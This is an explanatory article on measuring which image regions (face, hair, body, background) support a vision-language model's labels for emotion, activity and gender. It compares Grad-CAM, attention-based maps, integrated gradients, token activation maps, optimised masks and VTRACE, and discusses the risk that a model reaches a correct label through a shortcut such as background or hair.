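# Which parts of an image support a vision-language model's label: measuring visual grounding by region

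## What it means for a label to rest on the image

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and some text and produces text, or scores how well the two match. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about them and sort them into categories, including categories of people such as happy or angry, male or female, and nurse or doctor. Regional grounding analysis tries to find which part of the image such a label came from. An analyst computes a heat map for the label, divides the image into regions such as face, hair, body and background, and compares the regions' scores.

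Asked for the emotion of a woman smiling in a photograph of a birthday party, a VLM answers "happy". The smile may have produced that label, but so may the balloons behind her, if party pictures in the training data mostly came with cheerful captions. Her long hair could also have produced it, if the training data paired happiness with women more often than with men. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports of such a skew. The label is the same, and correct, in every case, so it can't show which part of the image produced it.

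The balloons may be valid evidence. *A Controlled Study of CLIP-Based Body-Scene Fusion for Emotion Recognition in Context* (2026) reports earlier findings that emotion recognition improves when a model gets the scene as well as the person, and notes that posture and surroundings can stay informative when the face is blurred, small or missing. So the analyst has to decide beforehand which region counts as proper evidence for a label (the expected region). For emotions, Dogan and colleagues choose the face, which is much easier to defend than hair would be.

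### From pixels to a word

Most VLMs that write text consist of a vision encoder, a small projector and a language model (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026, *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*).

The vision encoder cuts the image into small squares called patches and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. In Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, the image measures 896 by 896 pixels and each patch 14 by 14, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). That makes 4,096 patches in a 64 by 64 grid. Gemma 3 then averages neighbouring vectors down to a 16 by 16 grid, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens. Each token covers a square 56 pixels on a side, which may be large enough to contain a whole face at the back of a group photograph.

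The encoder also mixes information between patches. The vector at the position of the woman's mouth can therefore contain information about the balloons, so a vector's position in the grid is only a rough guide to what it represents.

The projector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The first version of LLaVA, the model family that Dogan and colleagues study, does this with a single trainable matrix (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The language model then processes the converted vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the question's tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

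From that sequence the language model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose that "happy" has a logit of 6, "neutral" 4 and "sad" 1, and that no other token matters. Their probabilities are about 88, 12 and just under 1 percent. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes this loop at textbook length. If a change to the image lowered the logit of "happy" from 6 to 5, its probability would drop to 72 percent and the output would still be "happy". Regional analysis uses logits because they can change even when the output word stays the same.

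Researchers get a label from a model in more than one way. Dogan and colleagues put a closed list in the prompt (happiness, sadness, fear, anger, neutral, unsure), ask for a short description, and search the output for the label token, the word piece that states the category. If the output contains no label from the list, they skip the image. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) uses next-token probabilities instead of free text. It gives the model the image and the beginning of a sentence, such as "The doctor and", and compares the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next token. This method produces a label for every image, including those for which the model would have written neither word on its own.

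The other kind of VLM, of which CLIP is the best-known example, generates no text. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each produces a single vector. To label the party photograph, an analyst writes one caption per candidate label, such as "a photo of a happy person" and "a photo of a sad person". As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes, CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image's vector and each caption's vector, multiplies it by a scaling factor and applies softmax across the captions. Each label's probability therefore depends on the other candidates, so removing "excited" raises the probability of "happy" even though the image hasn't changed. Because CLIP has no label token, a heat map has to explain the similarity score instead.

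### Pointing, overlap and dependence

Researchers use "grounding" for at least three different things, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

Pointing means returning the location of a named object. *Investigating the Role of Attribute Context in Vision-Language Models for Object Recognition* (Buettner and Kovashka, 2023) uses one such task, phrase grounding, in which the model receives a phrase such as "red car" and returns a box around the car. Finding a face and naming its emotion are separate tasks, so a model could box a woman's face perfectly and still output "happy" because of balloons in the image.

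Overlap means that the heat map for an answer lies on the relevant object. This measure is closer to the question about the photograph because the heat map is specific to the label, but it can still mislead. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) examined attention, the weights that govern how much each token draws on every other, in the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On pictures of three-legged animals, the answer token's attention fell on the right details, but the model still gave the wrong count. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) also reports wrong answers when attention in the deep layers settles on the evidence. These results show that a heat map can highlight the right region even when the answer is not based on it. Both concern attention maps, though, and heat maps from other methods might do better.

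Dependence means that the label relies on what the region contains. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, similarly define visual grounding as reliance on the parts of the image that are relevant to the question. They also distinguish plausible explanations, which make sense to a human reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model arrived at its output. A heat map that highlights a smile is plausible at first glance, but showing that it is faithful takes further work. Their test compares the model's answers when it receives all the objects in a scene, only the relevant ones, or only the irrelevant ones.

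The question about the party photograph concerns dependence. A label counts as grounded only if it depends on the expected region.

A model's own report of which parts of an image it used is weak evidence of what its label rests on. In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) took 93 scenes already separated into layers, roughly one object to a layer, and had VLMs answer questions and list the layers that supported each answer. As questions required more layers, the accuracy of the lists fell much faster than that of the answers. Even when a list is correct, Teja and colleagues are careful not to treat it as a record of the model's internal reasoning.

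### Why a correct label is not enough

A model can reach the correct label through a shortcut, a cue that often appears with the label in the training data but is not what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Buettner and Kovashka give the example of a model that recognises a bear by the forest behind it. If the test photographs also show bears in forests, accuracy stays high and the test does not reveal the fault.

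Current VLMs rely on many spurious correlations. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a baseline model on images that kept an object's usual surroundings but not the object itself. The model reported the absent object in 56 to 65 percent of cases. The images were designed to expose this fault, so the figures are a poor guide to how often it happens with ordinary photographs.

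In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) took ordinary photographs and blacked out the object that a question asked about. On POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects, Qwen3-VL-32B confirmed the object's presence 96 percent of the time with the original photographs and 90 percent of the time with the object blacked out. The black silhouette preserves the object's outline, which probably explains part of the 90 percent. When the researchers blacked out the whole rectangle around the object, the model still confirmed the object's presence 74 percent of the time.

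A model can also answer correctly from the text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. On average the models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy. Some of that is luck, because random guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. Lee and colleagues report the chance level alongside their results for GLM-5.2, a language model to which they attached a vision encoder. On MMMU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with pictures, the model scored 63.6 percent without images and 71.4 percent with them, where random guessing would score 26.4. On the single-image tasks of BLINK, a test of visual perception, it scored 41.7 percent without images, no better than chance, and 50.9 with them. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) found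 that six open models scored only 1 to 9 percent without the image on a benchmark with controlled phrasing. How well models score without images therefore depends heavily on how the questions are written.

When a model labels photographs of people, the prompt is the same for every image, unlike in these benchmarks, so its wording can't reveal which photograph shows a happy person. But it can bias every answer in the same direction. If 70 percent of the people in a collection are happy, a model that always outputs "happy" is right 70 percent of the time. Researchers can measure this bias by removing the image. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) asks VLMs to guess whether a faceless figure at work is male or female, then asks the same question without an image.

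A model can tilt this way even when it has the visual information. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) examines cases such as a blue banana that a model calls yellow. Across ten VLMs, the models that gave the wrong answer encoded the visual evidence as strongly as those that gave the right one. The banana's actual colour could be read from inside the network, but the final logits favoured yellow.

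### An early test: "man" and "woman" in captions

The worry is older than today's VLMs. Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, suspected that captioning networks wrote "man" or "woman" because of a snowboard or a kitchen rather than the person. They took 1,000 photographs, half with "woman" in their human-written captions and half with "man". They blanked out each image one square at a time and recorded how much less probable the gender word became. If the square that mattered most lay on the person, the image counted as a hit. An ordinary captioning network scored 42.8 percent, against 21.3 percent for a point picked at random. The person clearly mattered, then, but in more than half of the images the most influential spot was somewhere else. (The measure is crude: only the single highest point counts, and a hit on the person's jacket is worth as much as a hit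 on the face.)

The same researchers trained a network called Equalizer, penalising it for favouring either gender word when a mask covered the person. In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) report that Equalizer cut gender errors from 20.3 to 8.1 percent. The hit rate, this time measured on heat maps from a method called Grad-CAM, rose much less, from 40.7 to 48.7 percent. In one example of what they call being right for the wrong reasons, the ordinary network correctly wrote that a man was holding a tennis racquet, but its heat map for "man" peaked away from him.

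### The procedure in four steps

The 2018 test distinguished only the person from everything else. Dogan and colleagues divide the person too, which is what the question about smile, hair and party needs. Their procedure measures overlap, and the analyst infers dependence from it. That inference can fail, and tests that alter the image can check it. The steps are these:

1. Choose the label. The model picks from a closed list, and the analyst finds the label token in the output. The logit of that token is the quantity to explain.
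2. Make the heat map. Dogan and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which estimates from gradients how strongly each part of the image supports the logit. For their model this gives a grid of 24 by 24 values, which they enlarge to the size of the photograph.
3. Draw the regions. One program detects the face and another outlines the hair. The body comes from boxes that human annotators drew, and the background is whatever remains. For close-up portraits Dogan and colleagues leave the body out.
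4. Score the regions. The analyst averages the heat map inside each region, rescales the averages so that they add up to one for each image, and then takes the mean over all images in the category. If "happy" rests on the smile, the face should come out high; a high score for hair or background is a reason to suspect a shortcut.

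## From a chosen label to a heat map

A heat map explains a number, so when a model writes sentences, the analyst first has to find a number to explain. Dogan and colleagues use the logit of the label token at the position where it occurs in the answer. They ask LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to the first LLaVA, for a description of at most 50 to 60 words. Besides the closed list of emotions, they have a list of eleven activities, including "sports", "posing" and "helping and caring".

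### Which word counts as the label

In most answers, only one token matches a listed label. Sometimes the model repeats the list before it names a category, so "sports" appears once in the list and again in "the activity shown is sports". Dogan and colleagues then use the second occurrence, because the model copies the first from the prompt whatever the photograph shows, and a heat map for it would show what influenced the copying. If the answer names the category and then elaborates ("The activity is sports. The sport they are playing is basketball"), they use the first occurrence.

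When a label has several main words, such as "helping and caring", Dogan and colleagues compute the heat map for whichever comes first in the part of the answer that names the category. This seems the right choice, based on an experiment that Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) ran for another purpose in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*. They blurred a painting completely and compared the probability of each word piece in the original answer with and without the blur. The later pieces of "Leonardo da Vinci" stayed about as probable as before, because the earlier pieces had already determined them. "Caring" is probably also largely determined by "helping and", so a heat map for it would mostly explain how the model completed the phrase rather than why it chose the label.

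This can also happen within a word. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split "happiness" into several pieces, and the model's choice of the first piece largely determines the word. Dogan and colleagues compare single tokens with whole labels, which leaves open how to handle a label split into several tokens.

An answer such as "she is beaming at her friends" contains none of the listed labels, so Dogan and colleagues skip the image. They do not report how many images they skip, and these may not be a random sample. A model may well omit the label more often when the face is small, blurred or turned away, and in those photographs it would have to rely on posture or surroundings. Suppose that 60 of 100 photographs show a clear face, and that the model names a listed emotion for 95 percent of those and for half of the other 40. The analysis then keeps 57 photographs with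 a clear face and 20 without, so clear faces make up 74 percent of the images analyzed instead of 60 percent. The average face score would probably be too high. If the model also omits labels more often for men than for women, that difference will affect a comparison of the two.

An analyst can avoid the loss by fixing the beginning of the answer ("The emotion is") and reading the logits of all the labels at the next position. The study of "his" and "her" used unfinished sentences in much the same way. Every image then gets a label, but some of these labels are words the model would not have written on its own.

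The procedure accepts any listed label, even an incorrect one, which creates a separate problem. PHASE, one of the two collections that Dogan and colleagues use, consists of everyday photographs with human annotations of emotion and activity. The model labelled 93 of its 242 angry images correctly, or 38 percent. If the average for anger covers every angry image with a listed label, as the published algorithm implies, more than half of the heat maps in that average could be for "neutral" or another wrong label. The risk is much smaller for happiness, because the model labelled 82 percent of those images correctly. Grouping the images by the model's label instead of the annotators' would remove the problem.

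### Grad-CAM for one label

The first entry of every patch's vector, laid out in the grid of patches, forms a channel, which is a coarse picture of where in the photograph that entry is high. The second entry forms another channel, and so on. Grad-CAM estimates how much each channel raises the label's logit and adds up the channels, weighted by these estimates.

Let $y_\tau$ be the logit of the label token at position $\tau$ in the answer, and let $A^k_{pq}$ be the value of channel $k$ at row $p$ and column $q$ of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns. The gradient $\partial y_\tau / \partial A^k_{pq}$ is the rate at which the logit would change if that one value rose slightly and all the others stayed put. One could credit each position by multiplying its values by their gradients and adding up the products. But gradients at single positions fluctuate a lot in deep networks and give speckled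 maps, as Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, explains. Grad-CAM therefore averages them over the grid first:

$$\alpha_k^{\tau} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p,\,q}\frac{\partial y_\tau}{\partial A^k_{pq}}$$

The sum runs over every position in the grid, and $\alpha_k^{\tau}$ is the weight of channel $k$ for this label. All positions share it, and the heat map $L^{\tau}$ is the weighted sum of the channels:

$$L^{\tau} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^{\tau} A^k\Big)$$

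ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Take the party photograph and just two channels. Channel 1 has the value 3 at the woman's mouth and 1 at the balloons, and channel 2 has 0 and 4. If their weights for "happy" are 0.5 and −0.2, the mouth gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The balloons get 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.3, which ReLU turns into zero. So a region that lowers the logit looks the same on the map as a region that does nothing. (Averaging the gradients has costs of its own, which come up under the errors of heat maps.)

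A heat map's values have no unit, and their size matters only relative to the rest of the same map. Rescaling every map to the same total therefore produces a vivid picture even for a label that hardly depends on the image. To check for this, Xing and colleagues compute the difference between the original answer's log-probability with the real image and with a fully blurred one. If the difference is close to zero, a heat map has little to explain. On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that are hard for CLIP to distinguish, blurring reduced the answer's probability by less than 30 percent in 25.3 percent of cases for LLaVA-1.5 and in 3.3 percent for Cambrian, a model with several vision encoders.

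The gradient also takes the words already written as given. Suppose the model wrote "smiling" because of the woman's mouth, and then "happiness" partly because of "smiling". The gradient misses the mouth's influence on "happiness" through the choice of "smiling". A fixed beginning avoids this problem too, because the model then writes nothing before the label.

### Layer 9, and images in tiles

Dogan and colleagues take the channels from layer 9 of the vision encoder, which they call a late layer, but they do not give the encoder's depth. LLaVA-NeXT normally uses a CLIP encoder with 24 layers, which produces the same 24 by 24 grid they report. In that encoder, layer 9 counted from the input is before the middle, and more than a dozen layers before the one whose output goes to the language model.

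This layer may be a reasonable place to measure. The patches have exchanged less information than they will have in later layers, so a high value at the mouth is more likely to reflect the mouth itself. But Dogan and colleagues chose the layer for its high-level content, and a channel that responds to smiling as such, rather than to curves and edges, is more likely to appear in a later layer. Repeating the analysis at several layers would show whether the regional scores hold.

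The single grid is also odd because LLaVA-NeXT encodes more than one view of the photograph. It encodes a small copy of the whole photograph, then cuts a larger copy into as many as four tiles and encodes each separately to capture fine detail. Each tile has its own 24 by 24 grid. Dogan and colleagues do not mention tiles, but they stretch one grid over the whole photograph, so they probably used the small copy. If so, the map leaves out everything that reached the label through the tiles, which could be most of the evidence for a small face in a crowd.

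Xing and colleagues avoid this problem by applying a single mask to the original image. They rewrite the cropping step so that gradients can pass through it, which lets them crop the mask in the same way as the image.

### "Happy", or "happy" rather than "sad"

The logit of "happy" can rise for reasons that have little to do with happiness. For example, a visible face makes every emotion word more likely than "tree", so a heat map for "happy" may highlight the face regardless of its expression.

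Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a region adds the same amount to "happy" and "sad", it has no effect on the choice between them. An analyst who wants to explain that choice can use the difference of the two logits at the same position, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$y_{\text{happy}} - y_{\text{sad}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{happy}}}{p_{\text{sad}}}$$

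In the earlier example, the logits were 6 for "happy", 4 for "neutral" and 1 for "sad". The difference between the "happy" and "sad" logits is 5, so "happy" is about 148 times as probable as "sad".

Subtracting the map for one label from the map for another can reverse the ranking of regions. Suppose that, before ReLU removes negative values, Grad-CAM gives the face 3 for "happy" and 2.5 for "sad", and gives the balloons 1 for "happy" and −1 for "sad". On the map for "happy" alone, the face scores three times as high as the balloons, but after subtraction the face has 0.5 and the balloons have 2. The face supports both words almost equally, so the balloons do more to favour "happy" over "sad". The subtraction has to come before ReLU, which would otherwise turn the −1 into 0 and reduce the balloons' difference from 2 to 1. Negative differences are also worth keeping, because they mark regions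 that favour "sad".

Which rival to subtract depends on the question. "Happy" minus "neutral" asks what makes the woman look happy rather than expressionless, and "female" minus "male" is the natural choice for gender. An analyst with no particular rival in mind can explain the logarithm of the label's probability, whose gradient is

$$\nabla \ln p_c = \nabla y_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla y_j$$

where $c$ is the chosen label and $j$ runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, including $c$. This compares the label with all the others at once, weighted by how probable they are. In the example, about 95 percent of the weight among the rivals falls on "neutral" and almost none on "sad".

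Dogan and colleagues explain one logit at a time, so a high score for the face in their maps would not show that the expression determined whether the model's label was happiness or anger. The same is true of hair or background.

### What other heat maps measure

**Attention.** Attention weights are the easiest to obtain. Within a layer, each token's weights add up to one. A high weight on the mouth means that the token drew heavily on that position, regardless of how the model then used it. The model computes all its logits from one final vector after the attention steps are done, so the weights are the same for every label, and attention alone cannot produce separate maps for "happy" and "sad".

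*ViRA* (2026) makes a heat map from the attention between the reply's tokens and the image tokens. It averages this attention over heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer), divides it by the attention the same image gets when the prompt asks for a general description, and averages the ratio over layers. The map shows which patches draw more attention for this question than for a generic one, and the division should weaken patches that draw attention regardless of the question. The method uses only layers with full attention, which are 8 of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5-9B. This method and the others here work only on open models, because the developers of closed models don't release attention values or gradients.

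Attention rollout combines attention across layers. The standard version, described in *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), averages each layer's attention matrix with an identity matrix, which represents the information that a token keeps, and multiplies the results across layers. This follows information from the image to the answer over many steps, but according to Shen it also amplifies noise in deep networks.

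GLIMPSE, Shen's method, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of a word's logit with respect to that weight and keeps only the positive products. A patch scores highly only if the model attended to it and more attention would have raised the logit, so the map depends on the word. GLIMPSE then combines heads and layers, giving more weight to those with stronger gradients and, by design, to deeper layers.

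In its last step, GLIMPSE merges the maps of all the words in the answer, weighting each word by the model's confidence in it and by its connection to the prompt. If the answer mentions balloons before it says "happiness", the merged map will include the balloons because of that word, so a study of the label should use only the label token's map. Shen reports that the merged maps match where people looked better than earlier methods do, with a rank correlation more than 46 percent higher on the VQA-HAT data set. This makes the maps plausible, in the sense of Reich and colleagues, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful.

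**Integrated gradients.** A gradient describes only small changes around the actual image. If a smile half as wide would already have given "happy" its full logit, the gradient at the mouth is close to zero even though the mouth matters. Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from an uninformative baseline and adding up the gradients on the way to the real input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

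$F$ is the score to explain, $x_i$ is one number in the real input, $x'_i$ is the same number in the baseline, and $t$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). The attributions for the whole input add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. If $F$ is the logit of "happy" minus that of "sad", each attribution is a share of how much $F$ changes from the baseline to the photograph, which is a much clearer meaning than Grad-CAM's values have.

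But an attribution's meaning depends on the baseline. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) use a black image and replace the user's text with padding, so their attributions explain how the model's output differs from its output for a black picture with no question. Dark hair is already close to this baseline, which matters later. The researchers asked VLMs to rate how concrete a word is, from 1 to 5, while showing them an irrelevant picture. For "nature", which people rate at 2.92, Qwen2.5-VL answered 3 when the picture was plain white and 5 when it was a photograph. The image's share of the attribution was 0.2 percent for the white picture, and 7.8 and 9.9 percent for two photographs.

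That is one word, and Jiang and colleagues approximated the integral with only eight steps. They also took absolute values before computing the shares, so positive and negative contributions don't cancel and the published percentages don't satisfy completeness. To test whether eight steps are enough, an analyst can add up the signed attributions and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$.

Relevance propagation methods start with the label's logit and pass it backwards through the network. At each layer, they divide each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same and each patch ends up with a share of the logit. Simple versions break down at the softmax in attention, so AttnLRP, a version for transformers, adds rules that preserve the total there. It needs a backward pass for every token it explains, which takes a lot of compute for long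 answers but little for a single label. On MMStar, a benchmark that is hard to score well on without the images, Yuan and colleagues found that AttnLRP ranked image patches better than the six other existing methods they tried, including attention rollout.

**Token activation maps.** Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, do without gradients. After its last layer, the language model has a vector for every token in the sequence, image tokens included. It also has a set of weights for each word in the vocabulary, which turn a vector into that word's logit. Normally only the vector at the end of the text matters for the next word. Li and colleagues apply the weights to the image tokens instead:

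$$A_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(F^{v} w_i)$$

The rows of $F^v$ are the final vectors of the image tokens, and $w_i$ contains the weights of word $i$. The value at the mouth is the logit that "happy" would get if the model predicted the next word from that position, with negative values set to zero. So the map shows where the image tokens contain something that resembles the word, but not whether the model used it to produce the answer.

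These maps also highlight regions related to earlier words. In one example, the map for "fork" highlights a plate because "plate" came earlier in the answer. To correct for this, Li and colleagues average the maps of all earlier words in the prompt and answer, giving more weight to words related to the word being explained. They scale this average to fit the word's own map as closely as possible, subtract it from that map, and smooth out isolated specks.

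With a closed list in the prompt, this correction could remove much of what the analyst wants to see. The method never subtracts the map of an identical token, but it can subtract the map of a different token with a closely related meaning, such as "happiness" in the list when the answer is "happy". An exact match between the list and the answer is safer.

Li and colleagues test their maps by comparing them with the outlines of named objects, and report an improvement of 8.96 percent over earlier methods on captions from the COCO data set. They chose this test because altering the image also alters the text that the model writes. An emotion has no outline, so good results for objects such as forks and plates may not carry over to labels such as "happy".

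**Optimised masks.** Xing and colleagues search for the pixels whose loss does the most damage. Their mask $M$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 leaves the pixel sharp and 0 replaces it with its blurred version. If $I$ is the image, $\tilde I$ its fully blurred copy and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel, the masked image is

$$\Phi(M) = I \odot M + \tilde I \odot (1 - M)$$

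and the computer looks for the mask that solves

$$\min_M \; f\big(\Phi(M)\big) - f\big(\Phi(1 - M)\big) + g(M)$$

The score $f$ is the log-probability of the answer, counting only the words that blurring affects most. For a one-word label, it is the label's log-probability. The first term becomes small when blurring the chosen pixels makes the answer unlikely. The second becomes small when those pixels alone are enough to make the answer likely again. The penalty $g$ discourages large or ragged areas. Important pixels get a low $M$, so the heat map is $1 - M$.

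This method comes closest of these to measuring dependence, because it changes the image and checks whether the answer changes. It is also slow, and the search can settle on a suboptimal mask.

Xing and colleagues compared their masks with other methods in two tests. The deletion test blurs pixels in order of importance, so a good map should make the answer's score collapse early and give a low average. The insertion test starts with the blurred image and restores the same pixels in the same order, so a good map gives a high average. These are the results on MMVP:

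| Method | LLaVA-1.5: deletion | LLaVA-1.5: insertion | LLaVA-OneVision: deletion | LLaVA-OneVision: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 | 0.441 | 0.341 | 0.501 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.778 | 0.418 | 0.528 | 0.589 |
| Iterated integrated attributions (a relative of integrated gradients) | 0.401 | 0.805 | 0.576 | 0.551 |
| Optimised mask | 0.366 | 0.811 | 0.305 | 0.778 |

The optimised mask was bound to do well, since its search minimises and maximises nearly the same quantities as the tests. On LLaVA-1.5, the regions that Grad-CAM left cold mattered more to the answer than the regions it highlighted. Reversing the map, so that its coldest pixels counted as the most important, would swap the deletion and insertion scores, provided that both tests use the same blur. Deletion would improve to 0.441 and insertion to 0.679. The pattern was the same on the other three benchmarks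 that Xing and colleagues used for this model, though not on LLaVA-OneVision.

Dogan and colleagues use yet another LLaVA model, and perhaps a different layer, so this result doesn't carry over directly. Still, it seems risky to trust Grad-CAM on a new model without running such a test first.

### When the image competes with the text

Some methods divide attribution across both the image and the text, rather than only among parts of the image. Yuan and colleagues found that the image then receives little of it. The image received 0.7 percent of the attribution for a model's final answer when they counted only direct contributions, and 1.0 percent under IFR, an earlier method that traces the flow of information through the network. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a picture, the ten highest-ranked tokens under IFR included no image patches. Much of the ranking consisted of answer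 options, punctuation and words from the question.

One cause is that visual information often reaches the answer through other words. The models in these experiments reason in writing before they answer. In one photograph of an officer, the cap influenced words such as "wearing" and "badge", which then influenced the answer. The cap ranked 164th among 176 image patches by direct contribution to the answer. It rose to 51st when Yuan and colleagues followed the single strongest path, and to 2nd when they added up all the paths.

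Their method, VTRACE, does this addition with a matrix $\widehat W$, in which each entry estimates how much one token contributes directly to a later one. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the contributions over two steps, multiplying again gives three, and so on. Because tokens influence only later tokens, the series ends, and its sum has a short formula:

$$R = \gamma \widehat W + \gamma^2 \widehat W^2 + \dots = (\mathbf I - \gamma \widehat W)^{-1} - \mathbf I$$

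Here $\mathbf I$ is the identity matrix, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to longer paths (1 by default). The image's share of the answer's attribution rose as Yuan and colleagues included longer paths, to 1.6 percent with paths of up to two steps, 6.2 percent with up to eight, and 8.5 percent with paths of all lengths.

VTRACE then rescales the image scores as a group. It masks the image, the text, and both together, and records how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. If the falls are $D_{\mathcal I}$, $D_{\mathcal T}$ and $D_{\mathcal{I} \cup \mathcal{T}}$, the image's contribution is

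$$\phi_{\mathcal I} = \tfrac12\big(D_{\mathcal I} + D_{\mathcal I\cup\mathcal T} - D_{\mathcal T}\big)$$

The image's contribution is the average of the fall caused by removing the image while the text is present and the further fall caused by removing it after the text is gone. For example, if the fall is 3 without the image, 5 without the text and 6 without either, the image's contribution is the average of 3 and 1, which is 2, and the text's is 4. VTRACE would then multiply all the image scores by one factor so that the image receives a third of the total.

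Across six benchmarks, VTRACE improved on existing methods by 7.1 percent in insertion tests and 18.0 percent in deletion tests, both run on image and text tokens together. Most of the improvement comes from the paths, since removing them lowered average insertion from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the rescaling lowered it only to 0.602. The benchmarks are reasoning problems, such as geometry and puzzles, where a model writes at length before it answers. A one-word label allows far fewer indirect paths, though some can still run through the words of the prompt.

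A low total for the image does little harm to regional analysis. Multiplying every patch by the same factor doesn't change how the face compares with the background, and in the tests that ranked only image patches, VTRACE scored the same with and without the rescaling. But neither Jiang and colleagues' 7.8 percent nor any similar share measures how much of a decision came from the picture. Leaving out paths does affect regional results, because it changes the order of the patches. It lowered the insertion score on the image alone from 0.631 to 0.578. If the smile affects "happiness" through the word "smiling" while the balloons affect it directly, a method that counts only direct contributions will favour the balloons.

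## Choosing and drawing the regions

Before comparing scores, the analyst has to choose the expected region for the label and mark the pixels that belong to each region. Either step can change the conclusion, even if the model and its heat map stay the same.

Dogan and colleagues choose the face for emotions. For activities, they choose the body and the background, because arms and hands can show that someone is helping, and a playing field or equipment can show that someone is doing sports. They consider hair largely irrelevant to both emotions and activities.

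### The face as evidence for emotion

People judge emotions from the body and context as well as the face. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* describes experiments in which Aviezer and colleagues put disgusted faces on bodies in different emotional contexts. In the angry context, participants called the face angry on 80 percent of trials. In a second experiment, participants judged 80 percent of the disgusted faces negative when the context was disgusting, such as a man holding soiled underwear, but none negative when the body was that of a bodybuilder showing off his muscles.

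Those pictures deliberately paired conflicting faces and bodies. *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception* (Steward, Mewton and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader estimate by pooling 752 results from 30 articles. The experiments compared how often people chose the intended emotion when they saw a face or context alone with how often they chose it when they saw both together. On average, a conflicting cue lowered agreement with the intended label by 29.1 percentage points, and a matching cue raised it by 12.6.

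Adding a face changed people's answers about twice as much as adding a context (30.9 points versus 14.2). But the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how clear each cue was and whether the two matched. Their estimates were too imprecise to show that face and context affect answers equally. They also found signs of publication bias, so the real effects may be smaller. Still, the result weakens the case for treating the face as the only proper evidence.

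Context matters most when the face is unclear. *Faces in Context* reports that when faces were blended between happy and fearful, the body had the most influence on how people judged the most ambiguous ones. Finn, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of body posture on facial expression perception in Autism*, cite earlier research suggesting that posture also has more influence on people who distinguish expressions less precisely. A VLM that receives a distant face as only a few patches may rely more on posture for a similar reason. Mondloch, Nelson and Horner (2013), in *Asymmetries of Influence*, found that the effect also depends on the emotion, with fearful postures being especially influential.

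This evidence is much stronger for the body than for the rest of the scene, such as the balloons at a birthday party. Every "scene" in the meta-analysis also contained a body, so Steward and colleagues could not separate their effects. Experiments on posture have a related problem. *Postural Communication of Emotion* points out that many of them included props such as a headstone.

Such experiments measure what people say about a picture, which may differ from what the person in it felt, so Steward and colleagues write of agreement rather than accuracy. The woman's posture and the party are both evidence if "happy" means the label that most viewers would choose. If it means the emotion the woman herself shows, the party is weak evidence, because smiling and anxious guests share the same setting.

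Dogan and colleagues prompt the model to focus only on the expressions and emotions of the people shown, which favours the second meaning. On that reading, the face is a good first choice and the body a reasonable second. Heat on the background would still be a reason to suspect a shortcut.

### Hair and perceived gender

Hair is a strong cue when the label is a gender. According to research cited in *Caring or daring?*, people often can't tell men from women by facial features alone, and they tend to mistake women for men when hairstyle, jewellery and clothing are missing. Hairstyle is the most useful of these cues. People also associate verbal descriptions of physical attributes with gender. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) asked people to rate 316 such descriptions, and 53 percent had a significantly stronger association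 with one gender than with the others.

So a high hair score for "female" would match what human viewers do. An analyst can still call it a shortcut, because many women have short hair, but that is a decision about what the label should be based on.

A plausible cue may also matter little. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) started from the observation that most of the dark-skinned women a classifier got wrong had short hair. When the researchers ignored hair, overall accuracy stayed high and the gap between groups remained.

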